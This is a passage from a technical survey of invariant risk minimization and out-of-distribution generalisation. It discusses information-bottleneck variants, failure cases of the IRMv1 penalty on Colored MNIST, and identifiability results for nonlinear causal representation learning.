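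| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Classification | Partially informative | Yes | Yes | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| Regression | Fully informative | No | No | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Regression | Partially informative | No | No | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |

In the fourth row, ERM and IRM work only if the overlap is joint, meaning that every combination of invariant and spurious values in a new environment also occurs in training. Suppose Z₂ always equals Z₁ in training. Each bit still takes both values, but a classifier that uses only Z₂ has zero training error and fails when the two bits differ.

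### The information bottleneck

An information bottleneck limits how much information about the input a model retains. Among the invariant predictors whose average training risk is below a threshold, IB-IRM chooses one whose output has the lowest entropy. IB-ERM does the same without the invariance constraint.

In the two-bit example, suppose pᵉ = 0.9. A score that depends on both bits can take four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. A score that depends on Z₁ alone has an entropy of 1 bit and still makes no errors, so the bottleneck selects it. A score that depends on Z₂ alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its error rate is 10%, so the risk threshold excludes it.

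The information bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label is 1 when two independent invariant bits differ, apart from some noise, and a spurious bit copies the label with fewer errors than this noise causes. The spurious bit is then more accurate in training than the two invariant bits and has half their joint entropy, so IB-ERM would choose it. The invariance constraint excludes the spurious bit if its error rate varies between environments.

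For fully informative features, the guarantee of Ahuja and colleagues requires support overlap for the invariant features, a gap between the classes, and a risk threshold equal to ν. It also restricts how the spurious features arise in training:

Z₂ = AZ₁ + W,

where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded noise with mean zero. A classifier with weights v₁ on Z₁ and v₂ on Z₂ has the score (v₁ + Aᵀv₂)·Z₁ + v₂·W. If this score has the correct sign for every value of W, its average over W also has the correct sign, and that average is (v₁ + Aᵀv₂)·Z₁. Deleting v₂·W therefore causes no new errors, and it lowers the entropy because the deleted noise is independent of Z₁. So the solution with the lowest entropy ignores W, which it can do only by giving Z₂ no weight.

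Deng and Jia show that the restriction on Z₂ is essential. In their first counterexample, Z₁ depends on Z₂ rather than the reverse, with Z₁ = Z₂ + W, where W is −1 or 1. Z₂ is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other, so its sign always matches the sign of Z₁, which determines the label apart from noise. Z₂ also has zero entropy within each environment because it is constant there, so IB-IRM accepts it as a solution. In a new environment where Z₂ is always 1 and W is −2 or 2, the resulting classifier is wrong half the time, although both values of Z₁ there also occur in training.

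In the second counterexample, the label causes the spurious feature, which equals 1 or −1 in one environment and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other. Its sign always matches the class in both environments. The invariant feature, Z₁, takes six equally likely values from −4 to 4, and its sign determines the label. Both features classify the training data perfectly, but Z₁ has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the spurious feature only 1 bit. The bottleneck therefore selects the spurious feature because its entropy is lower. If that feature's sign reverses in a new environment, every prediction is wrong.

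Deng and Jia propose a method that recovers the invariant features in such cases, even from one environment. It requires counterfactual supervision, which is information about what the label would have been if the input had been different. The training environments cannot supply this information, so an engineer has to get it from another source.

The bottleneck also behaves less predictably in practice than in theory. Since entropy is hard to optimise, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output instead. On a linear benchmark with fully informative features and three environments, ERM and IRM had error rates of 42% and 45%, while the two bottleneck methods, IB-ERM and IB-IRM, had 0%. With six environments, IB-ERM had 2%, but IB-IRM had 43%. On a regression benchmark with partially informative features and three environments, IRM had a mean squared error of 11.2, compared with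 11.7 for IB-IRM and 13.4 for ERM.

Other papers also combine invariance with an information bottleneck. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) expresses both in terms of mutual information, and *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports experimental support for adding a bottleneck to IRM. Even with these results and those of Ahuja and colleagues, we still need to know something about how the spurious features arise.

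### What IRMv1 penalises

The second problem concerns the algorithm. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to replace the constraint in IRM with a penalty that measures how far a head is from optimal in each environment. The most obvious penalty, the squared distance between the head and the best head for that environment, behaves badly even in Example 1. If the representation keeps X₁ and k·X₂ and the head uses only the first feature, then for σ² = 10 the best head has a weight of 0.909/k on the second feature. As k approaches zero, the representation gets closer to the correct one, but the distance grows without limit, then drops to zero at k = 0.

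They therefore measure how much the head violates the least-squares equations. In the same example this penalty is 100k², which decreases smoothly to zero. A further difficulty is that shrinking the features and enlarging the head leaves the predictor unchanged but reduces the penalty. Fixing the head prevents this, and for linear predictors a single number is enough as the head. The result is IRMv1:

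minimise over Φ the sum, over training environments, of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·[derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]².

Here Φ gives the prediction itself, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the penalty is zero and the loss is convex, multiplying all the predictions by some number cannot lower the risk in any training environment. For squared error, this means

E[Φ(X)²] = E[Φ(X)Y] in each environment.

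The full invariance condition is much stronger. If the head can be any function, it could change each prediction separately, so a prediction of h must equal the average label among the inputs that receive it:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] = h for every h that occurs in the environment.

Under the scalar condition, predictions that are too large for some inputs can offset predictions that are too small for others. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this but left open whether it allows false predictors that the training loss would not rule out.

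### Colored MNIST

The main experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" did not reveal the problem. It used Colored MNIST, a synthetic task based on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but is flipped with probability 0.25. Each image is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but is usually wrong in the test environment.

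In the original 2019 results, a network trained with ERM had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 had 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network trained on grayscale images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% in the test. Label noise limits any predictor based only on the digit to 75%.

The comparison favoured IRMv1 in that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose its settings but not ERM's, as Kamath and colleagues point out. With random settings for both methods, Kamath and colleagues still found that IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss. However, selecting the model by its training objective would have led to a test loss well above that of always predicting zero.

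The label noise also matters because colour follows the noisy label, which makes the digit only partially informative. In a variant without this noise, where the digit determines the label, IRM does no better than ERM, as Ahuja and colleagues' account of fully informative features predicts.

### A false solution with two bits

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the digit and differs from Y with probability α. X₂ represents the colour and differs from Y with probability βₑ, which depends on the environment. Each environment is a pair (α, βₑ).

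With α = 0.25 and training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), the scalar and full versions of IRM both return the correct predictor, 0.5X₁. With α = 0.1 and training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), their predictors differ. The table shows the predictions when X₁ = 1 (those for X₁ = −1 follow by symmetry) and the losses, which are half the mean squared error.

| | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar IRM |
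|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if X₂ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction if X₂ = −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss at (0.1, 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM relies on the colour more than ERM does, and has a higher loss when the colour reverses. Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM in the last row, but their predictor gives 0.30. The order of the methods is the same with either value.

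The false predictor passes the scalar test because its errors cancel. At (0.1, 0.2), the two bits agree for 74% of inputs, where the best prediction has size 0.946 and scalar IRM predicts 0.956, slightly too large. For the other 26%, the best prediction has size 0.385 and scalar IRM predicts 0.294, which is too small. No single rescaling improves both. An unrestricted head would correct each prediction separately, but the corrections at (0.1, 0.25) would differ from those at (0.1, 0.2), so this predictor does not satisfy full IRM.

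In this example the failure affects the loss but not the accuracy. All three predictors have the same sign as X₁ for every input, so each classifies 90% of cases correctly in every environment, including the last. The false predictor's probabilities are too extreme when the bits agree and too close to 1/2 when they disagree. This matters if a hospital uses the predicted probability to decide on treatment, but not if it uses only the predicted class.

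### Why more environments do not remove it

The false solution has a simple formula, which Kamath and colleagues credit to Léon Bottou, one of the authors of IRM. Let ρ₁ = 1 − 2α and ρ₂ = 1 − 2βₑ be the correlations of the two bits with the label. For a predictor a₁X₁ + a₂X₂, the scalar condition is

a₁² + a₂² + 2a₁a₂ρ₁ρ₂ = a₁ρ₁ + a₂ρ₂.

Only ρ₂ varies between environments. Subtracting the equations for two different values of ρ₂ gives

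2a₁a₂ρ₁ = a₂.

Either a₂ = 0, which leaves the correct predictor ρ₁X₁ and the zero predictor, or a₁ = 1/(2ρ₁). In the second case, substituting back gives

a₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4ρ₁²)).

These two extra solutions exist when ρ₁² > ½, that is, when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, so they did not appear in the original setting, where α = 0.25.

Neither solution depends on ρ₂, so both satisfy the scalar condition for every possible βₑ. Because the condition is linear in βₑ, two different values constrain the solutions as much as infinitely many would. Two values are also enough for full IRM, but they leave only the correct predictor and zero.

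The example is consistent with Theorem 9 because its environments, like those in Example 1, violate general position of degree 1. However many environments there are, their risk gradients at a false solution all lie on a single line.

Additional environments can still affect which solution has the lowest training loss. Scalar IRM selects the correct predictor if the average βₑ is between 0.29 and 0.71, where colour is a poor guide on average. Below that range it selects the false predictor in the table, and above it the one with the opposite sign on X₂. Increasing λ from zero does not help, because the solution moves from the ERM predictor towards the scalar IRM one and puts more weight on colour.

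Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with logistic loss for α below 0.077. When they trained networks on Colored MNIST with α = 0.1, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM. Its test loss was about the same as ERM's, whereas the exact solution would have a higher loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with an architecture that processes the digit and the colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

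Researchers still use the scalar penalty. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) returns to the full condition, which for cross-entropy and unrestricted heads requires that Y be independent of the environment given Φ(X). Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, now says there is limited evidence that IRM outperforms ERM. He attributes this partly to how little information each label contains and partly to the non-convex problem that made approximations such as IRMv1 necessary.

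### Choosing the wrong invariant predictor

Full IRM can also fail even when the training environments correctly identify every invariant predictor. The invariance condition fixes the relation between the features and the label but not how often each feature value occurs, so an invariant predictor's loss can change between environments. This is harmless in Example 1 because the correct predictor has lower loss than the zero predictor in both training environments and in any new environment where X₁ varies.

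Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which the ranking changes. Two features, X₁ and X₂, take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the label is −1 or 1. The three values of X₁ are always equally likely. X₂ is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of its other values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. In every environment,

E[Y | X₁] = 0.3X₁ and E[Y | X₂] = 0.3X₂.

Both 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are therefore invariant, but the best prediction from the two features together depends on θ. Kamath and colleagues check every way of grouping the nine possible inputs and show that no invariant predictor uses both features, and that almost any two environments are enough to establish this.

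The loss, again half the mean squared error, is 0.47 for 0.3X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ for 0.3X₂. If θ is negative in every training environment, 0.3X₂ has the lower loss, so IRM selects X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero, and the loss of 0.3X₂ approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting zero. The OOD risk of 0.3X₁ is 0.47.

The difference is small in this example, but X₂ has the lower loss in every training environment, so neither reweighting the environments nor minimising the worst training loss would correct the choice. An engineer could avoid the mistake only by knowing that X₂ may become uninformative in future.

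Requiring the whole conditional distribution of Y given the features to be invariant doesn't help either, since both predictors already satisfy this. Requiring the joint distribution of the features and the label to stay fixed would exclude X₂, because the loss would then have to be fixed too. But this is too strict for many problems. For example, no representation satisfies it if hospitals differ in the proportion of patients with pneumonia.

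### Matching features given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a less strict condition, which they call MRI. It reverses the roles of label and prediction in IRM's condition and requires the average prediction for a given label, E[f(X) | Y], to be the same in every environment. Its practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that

E[f(X)Y] be the same in every training environment.

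Huh and Baidya attribute the failure of IRMv1 to its condition E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)Y]. Both sides can change between environments, so the condition does not require anything to stay fixed. The MRI-v1 condition compares environments directly. It is also linear in f, so with linear predictors and a convex loss the optimization problem is convex and every local minimum is global.

In the two-bit model, E[f(X)Y] = a₁ρ₁ + a₂ρ₂. If this expectation is the same for two different values of ρ₂, then a₂ = 0, and minimising the loss gives the correct predictor. If f is linear, MRI-v1 also correctly excludes X₂ in the case where the ranking changes, because E[X₁Y] is always 0.2 there, while E[X₂Y] varies with θ.

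For linear models in general, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all q spurious features if there are more than q environments and the vectors E[Z₂Y] are in general position. ISR-Mean requires the same number of environments for a similar reason. With two equally common classes, E[Z₂Y] is half the difference between the class means of Z₂, so both methods select features whose class means stay the same across environments.

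The guarantee assumes that the distribution of Y and the distribution of Z₁ given Y are the same in every environment. Example 1 violates the first assumption. Both E[X₁Y] = σ² and E[X₂Y] = 2σ² change with σ², which varies across environments, so MRI-v1 rejects X₁ and returns the zero predictor, whereas IRM finds the correct one. Neither principle is better in general. MRI suits environments that differ in how the label affects the spurious features, and IRM can also handle changes in the distribution of the causes.

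Arjovsky and colleagues noted that matching the distribution of features given the label could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in each environment. They added that this matching would fail if the mix of digits changed.

Huh and Baidya report near-optimal results for MRI-v1 on image tasks but give no proof for nonlinear models. In a linear regression with one invariant and one spurious feature, gradient descent on IRMv1 usually ended at a wrong solution that depended on the starting point. MRI-v1 reached the correct solution from every starting point.

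### When the exact IRM solution is optimal

In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) prove a theorem that gives conditions under which none of the three problems arises. They divide the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and fix the distribution of Y given X₁. The possible environments are all the joint distributions consistent with that fixed conditional distribution. Representations and heads can be any continuous functions, and a representation is invariant if the whole distribution of Y given its features is the same in every environment.

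For squared error, they prove that every exact solution of IRM minimises the OOD risk under four conditions:

1. Every representation that is invariant on the training environments is invariant on all possible environments.
2. The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
3. The feature space has at least as many dimensions as X₁.
4. The density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

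For classification with cross-entropy, the fourth condition instead requires that at least two labels have positive probability at every value of X₁. This excludes tasks in which X₁ determines the label with certainty, as the digit does in the noise-free version of Colored MNIST.

The second condition is a strong form of support overlap. Toyota and Fukumizu take X₁ to range over an entire Euclidean space, so features with a limited range, such as pixel intensities, do not satisfy it literally. The condition also applies to regression, where Theorem 9 needs no overlap. This is because a continuous function, unlike a linear one, is not determined outside the region that the data cover.

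Toyota and Fukumizu's set of environments is large enough to rule out the wrong choice between invariant predictors. They show that any representation that is invariant on all of them must be a function of X₁. The best prediction from X₁ is therefore at least as accurate as any other invariant predictor in every environment. In the example of Kamath and colleagues, the environments differ only in θ. If the set included every distribution with the same relation between Y and X₁, the relation between Y and X₂ would change in some environments. The predictor 0.3X₂ would then be invariant across the training environments but not across the full set, which violates the first condition.

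The theorem covers only exact solutions, so it gives no guarantee for IRMv1. Its first condition also assumes what general position is meant to establish in the linear case. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments would satisfy that condition in their setting.

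## Do any guarantees hold for nonlinear representations?

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend their theorem to nonlinear representations, with each training environment removing one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, as in the linear case. But they report that they could not formulate a "nonlinear general position" assumption and prove that it holds almost everywhere. Later work suggests that no such assumption exists for unrestricted functions. The positive results all restrict the functions, the latent variables or the ways in which environments can differ.

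### Why counting environments stops working

A linear predictor has d coefficients, so enough equations can determine it. Nonlinear functions are not limited to a fixed number of coefficients, so more than one may satisfy all the equations, however many the environments impose.

A small case of the Gaussian classification model shows how this happens. Let there be one spurious feature, Z₂, with variance 1 and a mean of 1 or 2 (times the label) in the two training environments. With equal variances, two environments are enough to make every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignore Z₂. Now define a bit T that equals the sign of Z₂, except that it flips when |Z₂| is above 3. T matches the label 81.9% of the time in both environments. (The exact cut-off is 3.0002.)

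A third environment with mean 3 exposes this bit, but not a slightly different one that flips only when |Z₂| is between about 2.29 and 2.92.

| Mean of Z₂ | Bit flipped above 3 | Bit flipped between 2.29 and 2.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 77% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 77% |
| 3 | 49.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 90% |
| −2 | 18.1% | 23% |

Each new environment adds an equation, which an extra cut-off can satisfy. Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that such a bit exists for any finite number of environments, as long as no spurious mean is zero and no two are exactly opposite. The bit may become less informative as environments are added, but it always carries some information.

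IRM therefore favors a representation that includes the first bit. If Z₁ has mean 1 and variance 1, accuracy in both training environments is 84.1% with Z₁ alone and 89.4% with Z₁ and the bit. The same head on this pair is optimal in both environments, so the pair satisfies the constraint exactly. In a new environment where Z₂ has mean 4, the accuracy of that head falls to 65.5%.

Stricter forms of invariance do not help here, because the whole distribution of the label given (Z₁, T) is the same in both environments. Allowing richer heads therefore does not rule out T, although Arjovsky and colleagues suggested that it would rule out more false predictors with fewer environments. The distribution of T given the label is also the same in both environments, so methods that match features would accept T as well.

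### A representation that changes outside the training region

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a different negative result for the same Gaussian model, with any injective function in place of the mixing matrix. Their Theorem 6.1 is about a representation that behaves well on almost all the training data and badly elsewhere.

The construction places a ball around each of μₑ and −μₑ, the centres of the two classes, in the q-dimensional space of spurious features for every training environment. If all variances are 1, each ball has radius √(εq), where ε is any number above 1. The representation sets the spurious features to zero inside the balls and returns all the features outside them. The head is the one ERM would produce, with weights on both kinds of feature.

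In high dimensions, almost every Gaussian input lies at a distance close to √q from its mean, so few training inputs fall outside the balls. Their share is at most

p = exp(−q · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With ε = 2 and q = 100, this is about four in a million. With q = 1,000, it is less than one in 10⁵⁴.

The IRM penalty is the squared length of the risk gradient with respect to the head. Each input contributes its prediction error times its features to this gradient. Inside the balls, the spurious features are zero and the invariant ones already have their optimal weights, so only the share p of inputs outside the balls contributes. The gradient is therefore proportional to p, and the penalty is proportional to p² times a term that grows only linearly with q and with the average squared length of the spurious means.

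The spurious features also usually lower the training loss outside the balls, by an amount proportional to p. For any fixed penalty weight λ, this reduction exceeds the penalty once q is large enough, because p² shrinks much faster than p. The false predictor can then score better than the optimal invariant one. With a million training inputs and q = 100, the expected number of inputs on which the two predictors differ is at most four.

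For the theorem to apply to a new environment, its spurious mean must be at least (√ε + δ)√q away from every μₑ and every −μₑ, for some δ > 0. All but a share

q′ = 2m · exp(−δ²)/(δ√π)

of its inputs then lie outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM's. With ten training environments, q = 100, ε = 2 and δ = 2.5, the required distance is about 39 and q′ is 0.9%.

The required distance is very conservative. An input from an environment whose mean is D away from μₑ typically lies √(D² + q) from μₑ, so most inputs fall outside that ball once D is somewhat above √((ε − 1)q), which is 10 in this example. If all the spurious means were drawn from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, two environments would typically be about 14 apart, so even a new environment from the same distribution would have most of its inputs outside the balls.

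### When the error approaches 100%

Behaving like ERM is not always harmful. The last part of the theorem gives conditions for a very high error. The ERM head must be reasonably good in every training environment, which Rosenfeld and colleagues express as

β · μₑ ≥ (1 − γ) · 2‖μₑ‖² for some γ between 0 and 1,

where β contains the head's weights on the spurious features. The new mean must also be a reversed combination of the old ones, −Σαₑμₑ, that is large enough to satisfy

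Σαₑ‖μₑ‖² ≥ (‖μ₀‖²/σ₀² + |β₀|/2 + s)/(1 − γ).

Here β₀ is the prior log-odds of the label, and s is the standard deviation of the ERM score within a class. Under this condition, the reversed spurious features outweigh the invariant ones by enough to put the average score at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. A Gaussian variable whose mean is two standard deviations past zero falls on that side about 97.7% of the time. The false predictor's error therefore exceeds 0.975 − q′, which is 96.6% in the example.

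To make the predictor fail, a new environment must both reverse the correlation and lie far from the existing balls. If the new mean is exactly −μₑ for some training environment, the inputs fall inside those balls, and the predictor correctly ignores the spurious features. A new mean equal to the reversed average of several widely separated training means can meet both requirements.

### Does the counterexample depend on poor overlap?

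Kamath and colleagues reply that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise the training environments. This fairly describes typical high-dimensional cases, where different means are about √q apart. But the theorem requires the new environment to be far from all the training environments, which can themselves be close together. Good overlap among the training environments would therefore not be enough to prevent the failure.

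Overlap with the new environment would not be enough for unrestricted functions either. In the example with the bit T, IRM selects a false predictor even though every value of Z₂ can occur in every environment.

A stronger reply is that both examples need unusual functions. One must behave differently inside and outside a set of balls, and the other must reverse the sign of a feature at exactly the right cut-offs. The results show that the IRM objective does not penalise such functions, though not that gradient descent on a neural network would find them. A guarantee therefore has to come from restricting which functions are allowed or from the training algorithm.

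Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that generalisation is possible if the training environments cover the space of possible environments, but argue that ERM would then do just as well. This is correct if the spurious correlation is reversed in some of the training environments. In Colored MNIST, every combination of digit and colour occurs in training, but the correlation is never reversed, and ERM does much worse than IRM.

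### Environments that vary analytically

One way to get a guarantee is to restrict how environments can differ. Kamath and colleagues describe each environment by a parameter θ, such as the probability that the colour disagrees with the label, and ask when invariance for a few values of θ implies invariance for all of them.

A guarantee requires more than the data distribution changing continuously with θ. Suppose the colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time for every θ below 1/4, and more often as θ increases beyond that. Even infinitely many training environments with θ below 1/4 would contain no evidence that the colour is unreliable. The paper's Proposition 7 shows that such continuous families exist.

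Proposition 8 requires the probability of every input and label to be an analytic function of θ, meaning that it equals a power series near each point. If θ ranges over a connected open set, an analytic function that is zero on any small region is zero everywhere. The distribution's values across the training range therefore determine its values outside that range.

When there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments in the family then identify all the invariant predictors. The argument has three steps:

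1. A representation matters only through which inputs it groups together, and a finite set of inputs has finitely many groupings. Nine inputs have 21,147.
2. For a grouping that is not invariant on the whole family, the difference in average label between two environments is a non-zero analytic function of their parameters. It is zero only on a set of measure zero.
3. A finite union of such sets still has measure zero, so almost every pair of environments exposes all the false groupings at once.

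The proof does not extend to infinitely many inputs, where the result requires training environments that fill a region of positive measure. The bit T shows that two environments, or any other fixed number, would not be enough, but a continuous range of environments excludes T. The accuracy of any such bit is an analytic function of the spurious mean, and by symmetry it is 50% when the mean is zero. If the accuracy were constant over a range of means, it would be 50% everywhere, and the bit would be useless.

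The proposition also requires a region of positive measure for the scalar version of IRM, even with finitely many inputs, because the predictions can take a continuum of values.

The result for two environments is also fragile. Rounding Z₂ to six decimal places leaves countably many possible values, and also limiting its range leaves finitely many. Some groupings of these values would then match the label almost equally often in both environments, and no realistic sample could detect the difference. The proposition also covers only new environments from the same family. In the altered version of Example 1, where only the variance of X₁ changes, the family is analytic but contains no environment that exposes X₂.

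### What it means to identify latent features up to a transformation

The other positive results model the latent features themselves, which also fails without restrictions. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) considers a recommender system that divides each user's preferences into a stable part and a part that depends on circumstances. Adding some of the second part to the first, and subtracting it again when computing the recommendations, leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the division. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) traces this kind of ambiguity to an impossibility result for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent variables from a nonlinear mixture.

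Suitable restrictions still leave some ambiguity, which papers describe in standard terms. Suppose an X-ray's latent features are lesion size, lesion density and scanner brightness.

- Up to permutation: the method recovers each feature separately but does not determine their order or names.
- Up to scaling: each recovered feature is a multiple of the true one, usually with a constant added. Lesion size might appear in unknown units.
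- Up to a componentwise transformation: each recovered feature is an invertible function of one true feature, such as the logarithm of lesion size.
- Up to a block: the method recovers a group of features together. It might mix size with density, but it includes no information about brightness and loses none about the lesion.

Identifying the invariant block up to an invertible function is enough for prediction because the head can undo that function, as it can undo a rotation in the linear case. If the recovered features are h(Z₁) for some invertible function h, the best head first undoes h and then applies the best head for Z₁. Prediction therefore doesn't require knowing which recovered feature is size and which is density.

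This requires a head flexible enough to undo h. A linear head can undo a linear mixture but not, for example, the cube of a feature. The training data must also cover the values of Z₁ that occur in new environments, because both h and the head are unknown at values the data doesn't cover.

### Invariant causal representation learning

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents invariant causal representation learning (iCaRL), a method with a guarantee for nonlinear representations and heads. The method first recovers all the latent features, then finds the ones that cause the label, and then trains a predictor on those.

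The guarantee assumes that the distribution of the latent features Z, given the label and environment, belongs to an exponential family:

p(z | Y, e) = Q(z) · exp(T(z) · λ(Y, e))/N(Y, e).

T(z) is a list of k functions of the features, λ(Y, e) contains their coefficients, and N(Y, e) makes the probabilities sum to one. Only λ and N depend on the label and environment. For a Gaussian feature, T contains z and z², with coefficients mean/variance and −1/(2 × variance). The paper requires at least two functions per feature. It also allows a neural network to add more functions, which lets the features depend on one another.

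The diversity condition concerns pairs of a label and an environment. There must be k + 1 pairs, numbered from 0 to k, for which the k × k matrix

L = (λ¹ − λ⁰, …, λᵏ − λ⁰)

is invertible. To see why, suppose two models with latent features z and z̃ fit the data equally well. Compare the log-probability of one input under pair i with that under pair 0. Everything that does not depend on the pair cancels, including Q and the effect of the nonlinear mixing. This leaves

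(λⁱ − λ⁰) · T(z) = (λ̃ⁱ − λ̃⁰) · T̃(z̃) + constant.

There are k such equations, and inverting L gives T(z) as a linear function of T̃(z̃). Under further smoothness conditions, the theorem identifies the latent features up to a permutation and a componentwise transformation. This procedure rules out the false bit T from the earlier example, because the model must fit the whole distribution of inputs and not just one invariant relation.

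With c + q features and two functions for each, k is 2(c + q). A binary label gives two pairs per environment, so at least c + q + 1 environments are needed. Any extra functions from the neural network increase this minimum.

The condition also requires the invariant features to vary. In the Gaussian classification model, their variance given the label is σ₀² in every environment, so L has a row of zeros and is never invertible. Example 1 also fails the condition because the variance of X₂ given Y is always 1. By contrast, ISR-Mean works only if the class means of the invariant features stay fixed.

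iCaRL finds the causes of the label by testing the recovered features in pairs. Two causes become more dependent once the label is known, and under the paper's assumptions no other pair does. For example, if a patient has a fever but not flu, another cause of fever becomes more likely. In a new environment, the method searches for the latent values that best explain each input and applies the trained head to the causes. Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting predictor has the lowest possible OOD risk. Besides the exponential family, they assume that there are no hidden confounders, that the latent features determine the input in the same way everywhere, and that the label depends on the environment only through the label's causes.

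The synthetic test of iCaRL is based on Example 1, with a random neural network that turns X₁ and X₂ into ten observed inputs. The noise in X₂ has a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test. The mean squared test errors were 28 for iCaRL, 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. Replacing the first stage of iCaRL with an ordinary variational autoencoder, which has no identifiability guarantee, raised the error to 1,175.

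These results support using an identifiable model, but all the methods did much worse than always predicting zero, which would have had an error of 1 because the label has a variance of 1 in this test. The test also does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because it has only two training environments and sets Y equal to X₁ without noise.

### A 2026 result for partly invariant features

*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) proves a related result in which only some latent features have to vary. Each environment is an experiment that alters particular genes in a cell, and the task is to predict the activity of all the cell's genes, with no separate label. The c invariant features have the same distribution in every experiment, and the other q features respond to the alterations.

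The responsive features are linear functions of each other and of the invariant features, plus Gaussian noise. The mixing is nonlinear, smooth and invertible. Each noise term has two Gaussian coefficients, mean/variance and −1/(2 × variance). For each environment, the paper lists the differences between these coefficients and their values in a reference environment, which gives 2q numbers for q noise terms. The paper requires 2q environments besides the reference whose lists form a full-rank 2q × 2q matrix, so 2q + 1 environments are needed in total.

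Experiments that only shift the means of the noise terms never satisfy this condition, because half the numbers are always zero. Each responsive feature also needs an environment in which the other features have no effect on it. Under these conditions, the training data identify the responsive features up to permutation and scaling, and the invariant ones up to an invertible linear map of the whole block.

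The theorem also requires the recovered invariant features to be exactly equal in an altered cell and an unaltered one, which is harder to satisfy. If the two cells are drawn independently, exact equality forces the features to be constant. The condition therefore makes sense only for matched pairs with the same background state, but sequencing usually destroys a cell, so researchers cannot measure it twice.

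Jiang and colleagues use an approximate version of the condition as a training penalty. In simulations with this penalty, the learned features explained 97% of the variance in the invariant block, up from 66%. Approximate alignment can therefore help even though the exact condition is unrealistic.

### Block identification through invariance

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) does not assume an exponential family. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover latent variables and their causal relations from data such as images. The paper argues that many methods in this field work by finding a property of the latent features that stays the same across datasets, and it derives 30 existing identifiability results from one theorem. The property may be the exact value of some features in two views of the same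 object, or their distribution in two environments. For IRM and similar methods, it is the risk of the best predictor.

The theorem identifies each invariant block if the recovered block has the specified invariant property and preserves all the information in the true block. Since the true block is unknown, practical methods often require the whole representation to reconstruct the input instead.

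The assumption that replaces general position is part of the paper's definition of invariance. Any smooth function that depends on a feature outside the block must fail to have the invariant property. Suppose, for example, that Z₁ has the same distribution in two environments and is independent of Z₂, which is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 1 or 2. The quantity

Z₁ + (Z₂ − 1.5)²

has the same distribution in both environments, because the two means are equally far from 1.5. A representation that stores this quantity and Z₂ can reconstruct the input perfectly, yet its apparently invariant part contains Z₂. These two environments therefore violate the assumption. The environments must also share one encoder, since separate encoders could give almost any feature the same distribution everywhere.

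Yao and colleagues compare this assumption to the "sufficient variability" conditions of earlier work. Like Toyota and Fukumizu's first condition, it specifies what the environments must rule out but not how many environments would be enough.

Their theorem does not identify the varying features in general. Stronger assumptions, such as the Gaussian model of Jiang and colleagues, can make these features identifiable too. Yao and colleagues add that their framework does not directly include proofs based on nonlinear independent component analysis with auxiliary variables, such as iCaRL's.

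One experiment tests whether the changes between environments have to be causal interventions. In a chain of three latent variables, it replaced the distribution of the middle one but let the third continue to depend on the middle one's old value, which no real intervention could do. The learned block explained 86% and 87% of the variance in the two unchanged variables and 7% in the middle one. The change in distribution was enough to separate them, even though it had no causal interpretation.

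An engineer still has to choose the right property, since requiring a fixed distribution would exclude X₁ in Example 1. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to make this choice from the data. They consider three distributions that might stay fixed: that of the features, that of the features given the label, and that of the label given the features. Their method favours whichever condition a predictive representation can satisfy most closely.

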